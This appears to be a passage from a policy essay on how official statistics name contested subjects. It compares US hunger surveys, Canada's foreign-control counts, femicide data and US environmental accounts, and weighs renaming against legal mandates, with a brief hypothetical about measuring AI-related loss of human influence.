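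The name was dull, and the first results were not alarming, since new discoveries had roughly made up for what companies extracted. Congress still told the Bureau that year to stop the work and get an outside review. Alan Mollohan, a congressman from the coal state of West Virginia, reportedly feared that somebody would use the figures to claim that the coal industry contributed nothing to the country.

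Mollohan and his allies asked what the figures might later show and who would use them. Neither the name nor the lack of alarming results misled them.

The outside review, *Nature's Numbers*, was published in 1999 by a National Academies panel led by the economist William Nordhaus. It supported the Bureau's work on the accounts and urged Congress to let it resume, but Congress did not fund a new programme. The Biden administration released a national strategy for building such statistics in January 2023, almost three decades after the first accounts.

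The United Nations had only an interim handbook on environmental accounting when the Bureau published its figures. The UN Statistical Commission adopted a full standard in 2012, and the international rules for national accounts, revised in 2025, now treat the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production. A full standard at the time might have made it harder for Congress to present the American accounts as an experiment with an agenda, but Congress could still have refused to fund them.

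### What the cases have in common

The cases differ in several ways besides their names.

| Subject | Name in the statistics | Legal mandate | International standard | Statistical reason for the name | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger in the United States | Food insecurity; "very low food security" for the worst category since 2006 | Weak: a 1990 law required a monitoring plan | None in 1995; the UN later built a scale on the same approach | Strong: the survey did not measure individual hunger | Figures for 1995 to 2024, then cancelled |
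| Foreign domination in Canada | Foreign control | Strong: a 1962 law and a yearly report to Parliament | None in 1962; later rules on foreign investment also use a majority of votes | Moderate: voting rights are observable, but domination is not | Still published |
| Killings of women | Gender-related killings, with "femicide" beside it | Varies by country | UN framework of 2022 | Strong: legal definitions of femicide differ | Yearly UN estimates, with incomplete national data |
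| Resource depletion in the United States | Integrated Economic and Environmental Satellite Accounts | None specific to the accounts | Interim UN handbook in 1993, full standard in 2012 | Strong: the name describes the method | Congress stopped the work in 1994 |

The Canadian series is the only one of the three national series with a firm legal mandate, and the only one that has continued without interruption. The two American series had more technical names, and politicians stopped both. Three series are too few to establish a rule, and Canada differs from the United States in many ways besides this law. Still, on this evidence, sponsors have more reason to seek a legal mandate than to spend more time on the title.

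An international standard offers less protection than a law. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization built a food insecurity scale from questions much like the American ones, and governments made it an indicator for the Sustainable Development Goals. The United States cancelled its survey anyway. A standard can still help a new subject get started elsewhere, because an agency can copy a tested definition. According to the National Research Council, Israel, Brazil and Colombia had adapted the American questions for national surveys by 2006. In Brazil, the technical measure coexisted with the president's campaign promise of "zero hunger".

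### Why "Beyond GDP" indicators have had little influence

Researchers have also studied why new indicators go unused once published. Since the 2000s a loose movement called "Beyond GDP" has promoted measures of well-being, sustainability and social progress to supplement or replace GDP. It has produced hundreds of indicators, and many official agencies now publish some of them. But few of these indicators have influenced government decisions nearly as much as GDP has.

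BRAINPOoL, an EU-funded research project that ended in 2014, asked the producers and intended users of these indicators what was going wrong. Poor data were only part of the problem. Ministers often saw no political reason to use the figures, and officials worked in departments organized around other targets. They also lacked an agreed account of what a government should do when an indicator rose or fell. A finance minister can turn to familiar theories and remedies when GDP falls, but ministers have much less guidance when national well-being drops by two points.

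The economist Rutger Hoekstra adds another explanation in *Replacing GDP by 2030* (2019). GDP has one set of international rules, and economists everywhere learn its terms. Its rivals come from many separate groups, each with its own vocabulary and index, so they compete with one another as well as with GDP. Renaming can make this worse. If one country measured "human influence", another "meaningful agency" and a third "decision autonomy", users could not compare the figures, however neutral each name was.

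An openly value-laden name does not always prevent official use. In 2010 Maryland began publishing a Genuine Progress Indicator, which adjusts consumer spending for things such as inequality, pollution and unpaid housework. The name implies that other measures of progress are not genuine. Anders Hayden and Jeffrey Wilson studied the experiment and found that the indicator had only modest effects on policy.

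Most of this research concerns how figures are used after publication, a later stage than uptake. It still matters to an agency deciding whether to adopt a new indicator, because the indicator's usefulness depends on whether anyone will act on the figures. A regulator's explanation of what she would do with them is a better argument for a new series than an inoffensive title.

### How the three premises hold up

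A neutral name does not reliably remove the appearance of advocacy. The USDA called its own reports "liberal fodder" after almost two decades of neutral labels, and a satellite account for minerals made coal interests nervous. In 2006, removing a charged word itself looked political. A descriptive name still gives critics one less thing to attack. "Very low food security" is hard to present as a slogan, so the department had to attack the study's origins and supposed purpose instead, but it still ended the series.

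There is less support for the claim that these subjects were kept out because they looked like advocacy. The lack of a workable definition held back American hunger statistics before the 1990s, and missing police records still hold back figures on femicide. In Canada, the statistics began because Parliament was worried about foreign domination. The American environmental accounts are the clearest case of political suspicion stopping official figures, but they already had a technical name. In none of the four cases did an agency clearly refuse a subject under a charged name and then accept the same measure under a neutral one. The American experts of 1990 come closest, since they hoped new terms would make the debate more objective, but they also changed the concept.

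The best-supported claim is that renamed concepts are still useful. Researchers, legislators and charities relied on the food security figures for decades, and some of the people who most disliked the labels now want the series back. Canadians can track foreign control, even if voting rights don't capture everything that worried them in 1962. But users lost something each time. The American household survey didn't show how many individuals were hungry, and Canada's count doesn't show what foreign owners do with their power. Someone who wanted figures on human influence and got a count of automated decisions would lose more, because the two are less closely linked than food insecurity and hunger.

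This makes a modest case for renaming when the descriptive name is also more accurate. The National Research Council's best argument against "hunger" was that the questions did not measure it, and people of any political view could check this by reading the questionnaire. A survey about who approves loans would not measure "disempowerment" either, so an agency could reject that title as inaccurate without taking a position on AI risk. That is a stronger defence than saying the word might upset someone, and it would still hold if a later government wanted a more alarming title.

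Four cases can't show how often renaming works, and people remember these four because somebody fought over them or wrote an international framework. If officials quietly rejected a dozen subjects under neutral names, few historians would have noticed. The four cases may also leave out successes, since a subject that entered statistics easily under a new name may have left no dispute to study.

There is also no controlled comparison. In 2006 the labels changed while the American food survey stayed the same, but the series was already official, so the episode can show how people react to a new name but not whether a new name gets a subject accepted. If the reports had kept the word "hunger", the statistics might have ended much sooner, or lasted longer because a government would find it more embarrassing to cancel a count of the hungry. Researchers could learn more from the UN framework on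 killings of women, because statistical agencies in many countries are deciding whether to adopt the same definition and which of its two names to use. They could compare agencies with similar laws, budgets and police records to see whether those that publish under "femicide" started later or faced more opposition.
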